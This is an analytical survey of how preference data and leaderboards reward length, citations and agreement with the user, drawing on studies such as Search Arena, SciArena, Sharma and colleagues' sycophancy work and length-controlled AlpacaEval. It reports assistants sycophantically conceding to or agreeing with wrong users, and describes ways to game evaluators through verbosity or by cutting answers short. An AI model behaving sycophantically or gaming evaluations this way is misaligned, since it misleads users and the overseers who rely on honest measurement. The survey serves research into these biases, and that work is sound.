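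To separate the two, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the intermediate piece so that it was longer than the excellent piece by about as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent piece had 1,200 words and the intermediate one 600, the new intermediate piece would have about 1,800. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their original pairs again with the new versions. They preferred the excellent piece 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 11 to 41 percentage points. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the scores changed from 0.86 in favour of the excellent pieces to 0.25 against them.

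Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the excellent piece's original advantage over an even split is associated with length, with a wide interval of 43% to 94%. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the excellent piece as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changes nothing else that matters.

The assumption that nothing else changed is doubtful, as the researchers acknowledge. A piece that has grown from 600 words to 1,800 probably covers more issues, and a lawyer may have good reason to value that. Nobody independently checked whether the longer versions were better work. The result shows that an instruction to write at length can reverse experts' preferences, but not that they were wrong to change their minds. Which piece was longer also seemed to matter more than how much longer it was. In the original data, lawyers preferred the better piece 64% of the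 time when the gap in length was smallest and 66% when it was largest.

The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, although the instructions allowed up to 20. In half of the original pairs, the two pieces differed in length by about 600 words or more, and reading 600 words takes about two and a half minutes at an ordinary pace. The median somewhat overstates how fast they worked, because each lawyer made three comparisons among the same three pieces and didn't have to read each one afresh. Still, two minutes leaves little time to check a clause against the source documents. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have been fast partly because they used shortcuts, such as favouring longer pieces.

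This problem also affects the study's main result. On other tasks, the same lawyers scored each piece against a checklist written by legal experts, taking a median of 4.73 minutes. The checklist scores ranked the higher-level piece first 54% of the time, compared with 67% for direct comparisons. Because the higher-level piece was nearly always longer, a method less swayed by length would also do worse on this test, so the gap doesn't show that checking item by item is worse than relying on an overall impression.

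Formatting is harder to assess from these experiments, because none of them changed headings, bold type or lists while leaving the words alone.

### How often people check

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct record of checking. The researchers asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. They randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five, and randomly chose whether these were search results for the answer or links taken from other people's questions. They added the citations after ChatGPT had written the answer, so the citations could not affect the text. The citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over a number displayed the web address.

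Participants looked at a citation in this way for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. More than half of the people who saw citations (114 of 197) never looked at any, and the other 83 did so for an average of two or three answers each. The 9.8% rate is close to the one in ten in the worked example, but looking at an address is a much weaker check than reading the page. An address might show that a link is irrelevant, but not that an encyclopedia gives 1967 where the answer gives 1963.

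Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even though few looked at the citations. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones, so some people noticed the difference. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with none. But participants who had looked at the random citations trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). Most people therefore seem to react to the presence of a citation, and only the few who look at it take its content into account.

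People who looked at citations also reported lower trust. Ding and colleagues interpret this to mean that people check when they are already suspicious, but looking might also have made them suspicious, and the study did not randomly assign who looked. If suspicion does come first, people have less reason to check a confident answer, which they already believe more readily.

These participants were not raters choosing between answers for a training set. They were paid two dollars for about 17 minutes' work, and they may already have known the answers to some of their own questions. Professional raters told to verify claims could well check more often. However, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier experiment with a search chatbot in which participants also rarely clicked on source links.

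Programmers who expect to have to verify an answer do check it, but they still miss errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 12 programmers pairs of answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Each pair had one answer written by a person and one by the free version of ChatGPT. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

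All 12 participants ran code from at least one answer, and seven said they had searched for unfamiliar terms or read documentation, but they still failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. Kabir and colleagues found that people often missed errors that would have taken a test run or a long read through documentation to expose. Each pair of answers got about four minutes, so some of the missed errors are borderline cases of what a rater had time to check. It is also unclear whether participants ran the code containing the errors they missed, or whether their tests were as simple as those in Wen and colleagues' pilot study.

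Seven participants said they missed errors because ChatGPT's answers seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. Six blamed a lack of expertise, but participants' self-rated knowledge of a topic was not significantly related to how often they overlooked errors. Such explanations are weak evidence, because people may not know what swayed them. Kabir and colleagues also can't isolate the effect of style, because the real answers they compared differed in many ways at once.

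They found that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong. But ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so about 62% would have been wrong even if participants had ignored correctness entirely. With only about 20 such preferences, the difference could easily be chance. Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time overall, and ten of the 12 named correctness as the main reason for their preferences. These programmers did take correctness into account, at least when they noticed that something was wrong.

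The time a rater spends is a poor measure of what they checked. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the correlation between the time people spent judging whether claims were true and their accuracy was only about 0.1. Someone can spend several minutes rereading a fluent answer without opening the page that contradicts it.

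## What recorded votes show about citations and agreement

In the experiments above, researchers chose what people judged and usually paid them for judging it. Public voting sites and released training datasets contain many thousands of other choices, some made by people who had asked the questions themselves. Nobody varied these answers at random, so researchers have to infer from the pattern of votes what voters were responding to.

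### Estimating what voters respond to

The usual method extends the Bradley-Terry model. Each language model gets a strength θ, and each measured difference between two answers gets a coefficient γ:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)

Here d₁ might be how many more citations answer A has than answer B, and d₂ how much longer it is. Fitting finds the strengths and coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. Researchers usually rescale the differences so that one unit is a typical difference, such as one standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.3 means that if two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one with one unit more of that feature wins about 57% of the time. Without the strengths, a popular model that happens to cite a lot would make citations themselves look popular.

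A coefficient still measures an association, not an effect. Suppose voters never look at citations but like specific, up-to-date answers. When a model's search goes well, it has more pages to cite and more details to report. Answers with more citations would then tend to win, and citations would get a positive coefficient. The model strengths don't remove this problem, because they describe how good a model is on average, not how well its search went for one question. Researchers could control for how specific each answer is, but only if they think of it and can measure it well.

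The difference between cause and association matters much less for training a reward model than for judging whether voters checked anything. If answers with more citations win, a reward model can learn to give them higher scores, whatever the voters' reasons were.

### Citations on a public search site

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to chatbots that search the web. Over seven weeks in the spring of 2025, visitors to a section of Chatbot Arena put questions to pairs of anonymous search chatbots, read the answers side by side and cast 12,652 votes. The citations were clickable links, so voters, like the rater of the Swedish answers, could check whether a page supported a claim.

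Answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.21. To test whether the content of the cited pages mattered, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims, each with its citation. The model then judged whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no significant effect. If voters had often opened the pages and acted on what they found, supporting citations should have helped much more than irrelevant ones. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between the two, though they describe their analysis as purely correlational.

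The two coefficients may look more alike than voters' reactions were. If the language model sometimes mislabeled supporting pages as irrelevant, or the reverse, its errors would have pulled the coefficients together. Miroyan and colleagues also don't mention controlling for length in this regression, and a longer answer has room for more citations of both kinds. Some of the irrelevant citations pointed to a page on a related topic or accompanied a claim that differed subtly from its source. A voter could have skimmed such a page and noticed nothing wrong.

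The result for contradicting citations is the most relevant to the Swedish example, where the linked page gives a different year from the answer, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Contradicting citations had no significant effect on preference. If no voters had opened the links, these citations should have raised preference about as much as irrelevant ones, because the two look the same until the link is opened. A few voters may have noticed contradictions and voted against them, or there may just have been too few contradictions to measure their effect.

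Voters' choices also varied with the kind of site an answer cited, which they could often recognise without opening the page. With the number of citations held constant, answers that cited technical sites, blogs and forums, or social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad or, for questions about recent events, out of date. Voters may therefore have been responding partly to the content of the answers and not only to the name of the site.

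A separate comparison shows that voters can prefer an answer for its content even when they see no citations. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary chatbot arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. Over 544 votes, neither version did significantly better overall, but voters preferred the version with search on questions that asked for a specific fact (p = 0.012). Since these voters couldn't see citations, some of the advantage of answers with many citations elsewhere may also come from better content.

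### Citations judged by researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern among researchers voting on answers to questions about scientific literature. The first phase included 102 researchers, each of whom had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. For each question, the voting site retrieved 30 passages from papers and gave the same passages to two models, which wrote answers with citations. The models wrote in plain text, without headings or bold type, to reduce the influence of formatting.

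In 20,832 votes, the number of citations hardly mattered (0.04). The coefficient was 0.155 for citations that supported the text and −0.154 for citations that were irrelevant or contradicted it. A language model again labelled the citations. Zhao and colleagues contrast these results with Search Arena and conclude that their voters prefer relevant and correctly attributed citations.

The researchers' votes were also fairly consistent. In a sample of 400, a second researcher from a closely related field agreed with the original vote 82% of the time, and researchers who judged the same pair again after at least two weeks repeated their vote 94% of the time. On Search Arena, experts agreed with users on 68% of a sample of 100 votes, excluding ties. Random voting pulls all coefficients towards zero, so noise can't explain why citation count mattered less to the more consistent group.

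Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They used a mixed-effects model, which is a regression that allows coefficients to differ between, for example, subjects or pairs of language models. They held constant the length of the answers and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. They also separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

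−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations of one paper score 0, and four citations of four different papers score 2. Eight citations spread evenly over those four papers also score 2.

An increase of one standard deviation in citation diversity was associated with a win rate 1.8 percentage points higher, while the same increase in the number of citations was associated with a win rate 3.5 points lower. These results are compatible because an answer can cite many different papers without citing each one repeatedly. Researchers seem to have liked answers that drew on more papers and disliked repeated citations of the same ones.

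Hou and colleagues found a negative association with the number of citations, where Zhao and colleagues had found a slightly positive one. The coefficient for length also changed sign, from 0.14 in the original analysis to a slightly negative estimate in the new one that was not significant. Both analyses used votes from the same site, though Hou and colleagues used only part of them and left out ties. Much of the difference probably comes from which other features each regression held constant, and a small coefficient that changes sign with the controls is weak evidence of what voters like.

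Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, in which people with or studying for doctorates judged answers to research questions. Diversity was again associated with winning (11.7 points per standard deviation) and the number of citations with losing (−6.5 points). The judges also tended to reject answers whose citations didn't match the reference list (−10.1 points), for example because the text cited source 7 but the list ended at 6. All 169 comparisons were between the same two models, and the regression didn't control for which model wrote each answer. If judges preferred one model for other reasons, the estimated effect of any feature that distinguished its answers would partly reflect that preference.

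A mismatch with the reference list is also easy to catch, because a judge can find it by scrolling to the end of the answer without opening any source. People in both datasets had access to the cited papers, but neither result from Hou and colleagues directly measures whether those papers supported the claims. The researchers warn that even experts may judge citations lazily or by rules of thumb.

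Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment with four language models as judges, none of which could open sources. They altered the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text unchanged. When they scrambled the words in the titles or replaced publication years with wrong ones, the judges chose the altered answer 6 to 20 percentage points less often. When they swapped web addresses between references, so that links led to the wrong papers, the judges chose it only 2 to 4 points less often, and the drop was significant for two of the four judges. The judges were thus much more sensitive to errors visible on the page than to an error that someone would normally have to follow a link to find.

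### Why the two sites differ

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the contrast between Search Arena and SciArena, but it could work in two ways. Researchers may open sources more often than other people do, and they may also already know the papers. According to Hou and colleagues, SciArena's citations give authors and years, so a specialist could notice that a familiar paper doesn't support a claim without opening it. The votes would then contain information about the source even though the voter didn't check it again.

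The tasks also differed. Only 19% of the prompts on Search Arena asked for a specific fact, while many asked for recommendations, analysis or practical help. A page can help with those requests without supporting the sentence that cites it. Researchers asking about the literature often want the papers themselves, so a misplaced citation is a more obvious failure for them.

Part of the difference may come from how the sites produced answers rather than from the voters. On Search Arena, each model ran its own search, so more citations could indicate a more successful search. Both models on SciArena worked from the same passages, so voters could infer little from a high citation count about how much material a model had found. How citations were displayed seems to matter less, at least within Search Arena. Miroyan and colleagues randomly switched between a standard citation style and each provider's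 own there and found no significant effect on votes, but they did not test citations with authors and years.

Separating these explanations would require an experiment that showed both groups the same answers, with supporting pages replaced at random by irrelevant ones. Ding and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ordinary users and found that irrelevant citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. This supports the idea that the mere presence of citations affects people, and suggests that the nearly equal coefficients on Search Arena somewhat understate the difference between the two kinds of citation. It doesn't show whether the SciArena researchers opened the papers. Judging by the votes, a reward model trained on Search Arena could learn to reward irrelevant citations, while training on SciArena would somewhat encourage a model to penalise them.

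### Agreement in Anthropic's preference data

The best-known analysis of agreement is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta often gave way to users. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. All five had learned partly from human feedback, so the researchers looked there for a cause.

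Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic had collected to train its early assistants. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these comparisons with a logistic regression, using a prior that pulled weak effects towards zero.

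On pairs held out from training, the regression used the 23 labels to pick the preferred answer 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data, and that read the whole answers, did so about 72% of the time.

With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of the crowdworkers' choices, though not always the strongest. The crowdworkers also tended to choose answers that GPT-4 judged truthful, and these two preferences conflict when a user is wrong.

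### Optimising against a reward model that favours agreement

Sharma and colleagues next examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had fitted it to people's judgements of helpfulness and a language model's judgements of harmlessness. Sharma's team used it for best-of-n sampling, with up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful.

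The results were mixed. As the number of answers to choose from increased, the selected answers became less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about a poem, so the reward model scored correction higher on balance in these two tests. But the selected answers were even less sycophantic when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's acknowledgement of it, before each conversation that the reward model scored. Less sycophantic answers had therefore been available, and the unmodified reward model had often given them lower scores.

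When researchers used the reward model to select among finished answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes about poems less often. But when Anthropic used the same reward model in reinforcement learning for Claude 2, the policy became more likely during training to repeat these mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what users liked. Sharma and colleagues say that the outcome depends on details of the optimisation, such as the mix of training prompts. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences can't be its only source.

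### Convincing errors against corrections

To compare agreement with truth more directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. Some answers only corrected the user, others also explained why, and the sycophantic ones argued convincingly that the user was right.

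The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence about the effect of agreement alone, because people had written the corrections without any supporting detail, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. When the correction included an explanation, the Claude 2 reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. In this comparison too, only the sycophantic answers had been selected from thousands of attempts.

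Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the highest-scoring answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. Always choosing a truthful answer when there was one would have lowered this to about 25%, because sometimes none of the answers was truthful. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but a sycophantic one scored higher.

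Five crowdworkers also compared each sycophantic answer with an explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder.

This experiment shows that raters can prefer a persuasive error to a correction when they can't look anything up. It doesn't show that people ignore facts they could check, or how often these raters would have checked if they could. Sharma and colleagues deliberately denied the crowdworkers access to the internet and other ways of checking facts, because they wanted to know how well non-experts can supervise answers on unfamiliar subjects. For many of the harder misconceptions, the crowdworkers probably had no way to find out the truth. They also weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so they had less reason to favour agreement for its own sake.

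### When agreement was warranted

Matching a user's beliefs isn't always a fault. If the user correctly writes that Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, a good answer agrees. The regression on HH-RLHF controlled for truthfulness, at least as GPT-4 labelled it, but it didn't separately measure how agreement affected votes when users were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) addresses this problem.

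The researchers built a grader from a language model. It first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. It then scores the answer from 0, for a strong challenge to the claim, to 6, for explicit endorsement. To test whether the grader detected inappropriate agreement, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers and discussed the cases on which they differed. The grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of the answers.

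Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied it to three sets of human choices: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time. They kept only conversations in which the user made a claim. Their main measure, given in the table in percentage points, is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

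| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

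Preferred answers were somewhat more agreeable than rejected ones in all three datasets, often by the largest margin where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people because raters generally like agreement. A separate count of inappropriate agreement fits this conclusion. The grader flagged it only slightly more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and almost equally often in Community Alignment.

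The overall margins look small partly because both answers were equally agreeable in many pairs. These ties made up 40% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Without them, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In the worked example above, a 55% preference for right answers changed the policy considerably under strong optimisation, so a 59% preference for agreement could matter too. The margins don't control for other features, though, so some of the more agreeable answers may have won because they were longer or better written.

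The two studies' findings on HH-RLHF are therefore more similar than their conclusions. Both found a modest association between agreeing with the user and winning the comparison, and Sharma and colleagues also found that truthfulness helped. The studies differ mainly in how much of the agreement they count as a problem.

Chatbot Arena is the clearest exception to the reassuring pattern. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a mistaken justification of how they had treated someone, the margin in favour of agreement there was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment it was −2.3 points, so annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. The exact sizes are uncertain because Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported margins for any group of more than 100 pairs. Near that minimum, the margin of error on the Chatbot Arena figure would be about 13 points either way, and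 the smaller figures for the other two datasets would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way each project collected judgements explains the contrast. Voters on Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own prompts and may choose whichever they like. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the requests themselves, and Community Alignment's designers wanted to study differences in values. This explanation fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people prefer agreement more strongly when they judge answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their users, questions and models, and nobody assigned the method of judging at random. And over all claims, the margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena.

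We also learn little about unchecked facts from the invalid moral claims, since a user usually can't settle a moral question by opening a page. But they show that agreement can attract votes, and a reward model trained on such votes may favor agreement on factual questions too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will rightly prefer answers that agree, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. They didn't train a model on any of the human data, so they haven't shown how often this happens.

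### Agreement from other sources

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models on rewards from a language-model judge. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO, small Llama models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The result shows that well-meaning instructions to an automated judge can reward sycophancy. It does not show how often developers write such instructions.

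They found a larger effect, without any further training, when they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. Across 14 models, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The users and questions were synthetic, so these figures aren't estimates for real products. But each model was the same with and without the profile, so a chatbot that remembers its users may agree with them more even if its developers haven't changed the reward.

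## Comparing models with response length held constant

Researchers can also use regressions like these to rank models. They estimate how an answer's chance of winning rises with its length, then calculate how often each model would win if both answers were equally long. Length-controlled AlpacaEval applies this method to a language model's judgements, and Arena's style control applies it to people's votes.

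### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of how well chatbots follow instructions. A chatbot answers 805 instructions like those people typed into an early public demo. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then compares each answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs the probability that it prefers the chatbot's answer. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. The test's designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because people in their data also favoured longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it became clear that developers could raise their scores considerably just by making their models write more.

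Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if the two answers had the same length. They modelled the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x as

P(m beats b | x) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · δ_x )

The first part, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the second part, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly the judge's choices vary with length for this model. Tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Its value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 for two, and a third adds only another 0.03, so very long answers gain little from further length. In the last part, δ_x is how hard the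 instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much a model's results depend on that difficulty.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero. The length term then disappears, and what remains is

100 · average over x of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · δ_x )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strength and difficulty terms add up to −0.4 on a typical instruction, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, which brings the log-odds to 0.36, so the model wins 59% of the time. Without the length term, it would win 40% of the time.

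The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model with the baseline turns 40% into 60%. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all models, and then fit the other terms separately for each model. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore does not change the existing scores.

The method depends on the difference in length between a model's answers and the baseline's varying across instructions. If the model's answers were always exactly 300 words longer, the regression could not separate the effect of those extra words from the model's general strength.

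Someone could also exploit the correction by keeping a model's answers where they are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cutting all the others to a few characters. The model then loses whenever its answer is short, so the regression attributes its losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ so that the regression would attribute more of the losses to the model itself. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and had almost no effect on ordinary models' scores.

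### What happened to AlpacaEval's scores

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the win rates for the baseline model and Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model.

| Instruction | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | Claude 2.1, raw | Claude 2.1, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% | 9.2% | 18.2% |
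| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| Give detail | 64.3% | 51.6% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

One added sentence moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by about 41 percentage points, but its length-controlled rate by only about 10. Across the models tested, controlling for length reduced the typical variation between the three instructions from 25% of the average score to 10%. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

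The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for a real improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena was also an imperfect standard, because its ranking did not yet correct for length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features instead of things that are harder to judge, such as factual accuracy. A plausible explanation for the closer match is that the GPT-4 judge favoured long answers even more than Arena's voters did, and the correction removed some of the excess.

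Models that wrote briefly gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Several preference-trained open models fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open-model developers having exploited the judge's preference for length.

They also tried simpler corrections. One averages a model's win rate when its answer is longer than the baseline's with its win rate when its answer is shorter. This correlated slightly less well with Chatbot Arena (0.95) and was far easier to exploit by cutting answers short. Another divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. It did surprisingly well, correlating at 0.96 and resisting such cutting better, but its result can't be clearly interpreted as a win rate at equal length.

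### Style control on Arena

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a similar correction for people's votes. The method, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, uses the extended Bradley-Terry model from the previous section, with one coefficient each for an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. A model's style-controlled score is its strength θ. Arena uses the same four coefficients for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's method fits a separate length effect for each model.

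The measure of each feature starts as the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, (a − b)/(a + b). For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, this is about 0.02, but for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 0.33. A 20-token gap therefore counts for more between short answers, where it is easier to notice.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The table shows how five models' overall ranks changed. Several models share a rank because their scores were too close to separate.

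| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The leading model, a version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, stayed first. Some rankings changed more on harder prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

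A coefficient of 0.249 can move a model by several places because the scores are close together. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, 0.249 is worth about 43 points. In a sample ranking that accompanies LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, only 63 points separate the first model from the tenth. A model whose answers were on average one unit longer than its opponents' could therefore lose most of that gap when length is controlled. How far a model moves also depends on the style of its answers. Claude 3 Opus rose more when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone than for length alone, even though formatting had the smaller coefficients.

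Arena now appears to show style-controlled scores by default for ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) implies this but doesn't state it. According to an August 2025 entry, style affects votes on search chatbots differently from votes in ordinary chat, so Arena would make an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. The log lists no reversal up to late October 2026. andreferretti's *Text style control is out of sync*, a post on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, provides some further indirect evidence. A user noticed that a model in the top ten on Arena's site was missing from the dataset of style-controlled scores, and a maintainer then updated the dataset.

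### How strongly voters favour length

Zhao and colleagues compared the length coefficient from researchers' votes on SciArena with those from three other voting sites. Miroyan and colleagues also calculated one for the Search Arena data in which users asked for a specific fact. The table converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer one unit longer than the other wins when the two are otherwise evenly matched.

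| Votes | Length coefficient | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 0.27 | 57% |
| Search Arena, all questions | 0.33 | 58% |
| Search Arena, factual questions only | 0.156 | 54% |

The unit is based on the relative difference in length between two answers, not on a number of words. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, then applies a further step that it describes only as "normalize" in its post. If that step divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, one unit is a typical relative difference between two answers on that site. Zhao and colleagues and Miroyan and colleagues followed LMSYS's approach, so their units are probably similar in kind, but a typical difference may be larger on one site than on another.

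Differences in how much answer lengths vary could account for much of the contrast between SciArena and Chatbot Arena. Suppose that one unit on SciArena means an answer 1.5 times as long as its rival, while on Chatbot Arena it means an answer twice as long. An answer twice as long would be 1.67 units longer on SciArena, and multiplying that by SciArena's coefficient of 0.141 gives about 0.235. It would win 56% of the time on either site. These spreads are hypothetical, but SciArena's answers might well vary less in length, since every model there works from the same passages and writes in plain text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena has less length bias and yields more reliable preference data. The coefficients alone don't establish this, and Hou and colleagues reanalyzed SciArena votes and found no clear preference for length once they held other features constant.

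The lower coefficient for factual questions on Search Arena is harder to dismiss, because the voters and the site are the same. It is still positive, so longer answers still tended to win, only less reliably, although Miroyan and colleagues take it to mean that users prefer less verbose answers to such questions. Answers to these questions were much shorter, averaging 168 words compared with 393 for requests for analysis. Arena's style control uses a single length coefficient for all the votes in a ranking, so it may correct too much for one kind of question and too little for another.

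The raters in the worked example above chose the longer answer about the Swedish changeover 70% of the time, a stronger preference than any in the table. However, that answer was four paragraphs long and the other was one word, which is probably a difference of several units. Search Arena has the largest overall coefficient, yet its leaderboard is the one that Arena decided to show without style control by default.

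### When a longer answer says more

Correcting for length could remove real merit, since an answer may be longer because it contains more that the user wants to know. LMSYS itself raises this problem. Explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better, and a regression on votes can't separate the effect of the added length from that of the better content.

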